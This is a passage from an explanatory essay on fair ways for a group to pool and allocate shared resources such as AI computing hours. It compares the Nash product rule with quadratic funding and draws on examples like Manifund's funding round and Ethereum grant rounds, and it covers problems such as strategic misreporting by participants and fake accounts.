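| Each spends alone | 100 × 3 + 100 × 2 = 500 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Nash product rule | 200 × 2 = 400 | 200 | 80,000 |

The rule puts everything into the library. Ana is better off than if she had let her hours go unused, but worse off than if she had spent them herself. She can get back to 500 by pretending the library is worthless to her, because the rule then gives half the hours to the tutor. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They prove that no efficient rule can guarantee that each person's contribution goes only to that person's favourite projects, and cite an older theorem that every efficient rule except dictatorship gives people reasons to misstate their preferences.

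The guarantee also compares contributing only with leaving the money out of the pool, not with anything else a person might do with it, so the rule doesn't solve free riding. It suits money that people have already set aside, such as a charity budget. In Italy, taxpayers can send 0.5 percent of their income tax to an organisation of their choice, but they can't keep it themselves. More than 10 million taxpayers directed over €300 million this way in 2017. Each taxpayer names only one organisation, and Brandl and colleagues argue that if people could list several, the Nash product rule could find a division that suits everyone better.

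### Money for AI research

There seems to be no public example of a group using any of these rules to allocate computing time. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) notes that the theory of participatory budgeting also applies outside politics. Chip hours resemble a city's money in the ways that matter for the theory, since they are limited, people can pool them, and projects need different amounts.

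The nearest real case is a 2024 charitable funding round that included some AI research. Manifund (2024), a funding platform, offered $100 to each participant from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Participants could give the money to any listed project, and a quadratic formula then distributed another $100,000. The budgets became unequal because people could claim up to $700 more for things like working full-time at one of the movement's organisations. An anonymous donor paid for everything.

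Manifund's account, *EA Community Choice*, shows where the $100,000 went. Act I, a study of how several AI systems behave when they interact with one another and with people, received $14,830. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received $1,501, and a fellowship in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received $575. Of the more than 50 projects, four got about 64 percent of the money. Participants were asked to reward projects that had helped them personally, so the amounts are weak evidence of which research was most valuable.

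### What the group still has to decide

Someone has to draw up the list of projects. In Wieliczka the municipality admitted 64, and reviewers for the Ethereum security round accepted 134 of more than 250 applications. If the ten people chose their list by majority vote, the six could exclude every teaching project, leaving the other four with no teaching projects to spend their 400 hours on. A fair list needs its own rule, such as admitting any proposal that two people support, and probably some common limits on dangerous proposals.

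The group must also count each person once. The Ethereum round accepted donors who had an expert's badge or a good enough score from Human Passport, a service that estimates whether an account belongs to a real, distinct person. Giveth, which ran the October 2025 round with Gitcoin, found false accounts that had passed such checks, although the new formula left those accounts with no practical influence. Organisers of another round kept donations secret so that nobody could prove to a briber how they had donated, but *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu’s Second Set of QF Rounds* found mixed evidence that this worked.

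False accounts do more damage under some rules than others. With quadratic funding, Ben profits from his extra accounts even if he supplies every hour himself. Under the Nash product rule, splitting his own 100 hours among ten accounts changes nothing, because the rule weights each account by what it contributes. But if the hours come from an equal allotment, each false account brings him another share. In that case, a secure register would have to be in place before anyone received hours, whichever rule they used to spend them.

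Quadratic funding also needs a subsidy, and whoever supplies it decides how large it is and whether it continues. *Quadratic funding without a matching pool* describes a version without a sponsor, in which each new contributor makes the others pay more. People would then have to commit before they knew how much they would owe.

Finally, the group has to decide how much of each share belongs to the common budget. City residents can't keep their part of a participatory budget for themselves, but people with 100 hours of AI time could if contributions were voluntary, and many would keep their hours and use the projects others funded. Suppose the ten agree that everyone must put in half. Equal shares can then fund three medical projects and two teaching projects of 100 hours each, and everyone has 50 hours left to use alone. If they put in only 10 hours each, the six who want medical projects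 have 60 hours in total and the four who want teaching projects have 40, so neither group can fund a single project. No formula determines where between 10 and 100 hours to set the contribution, and everyone has to accept the same figure.
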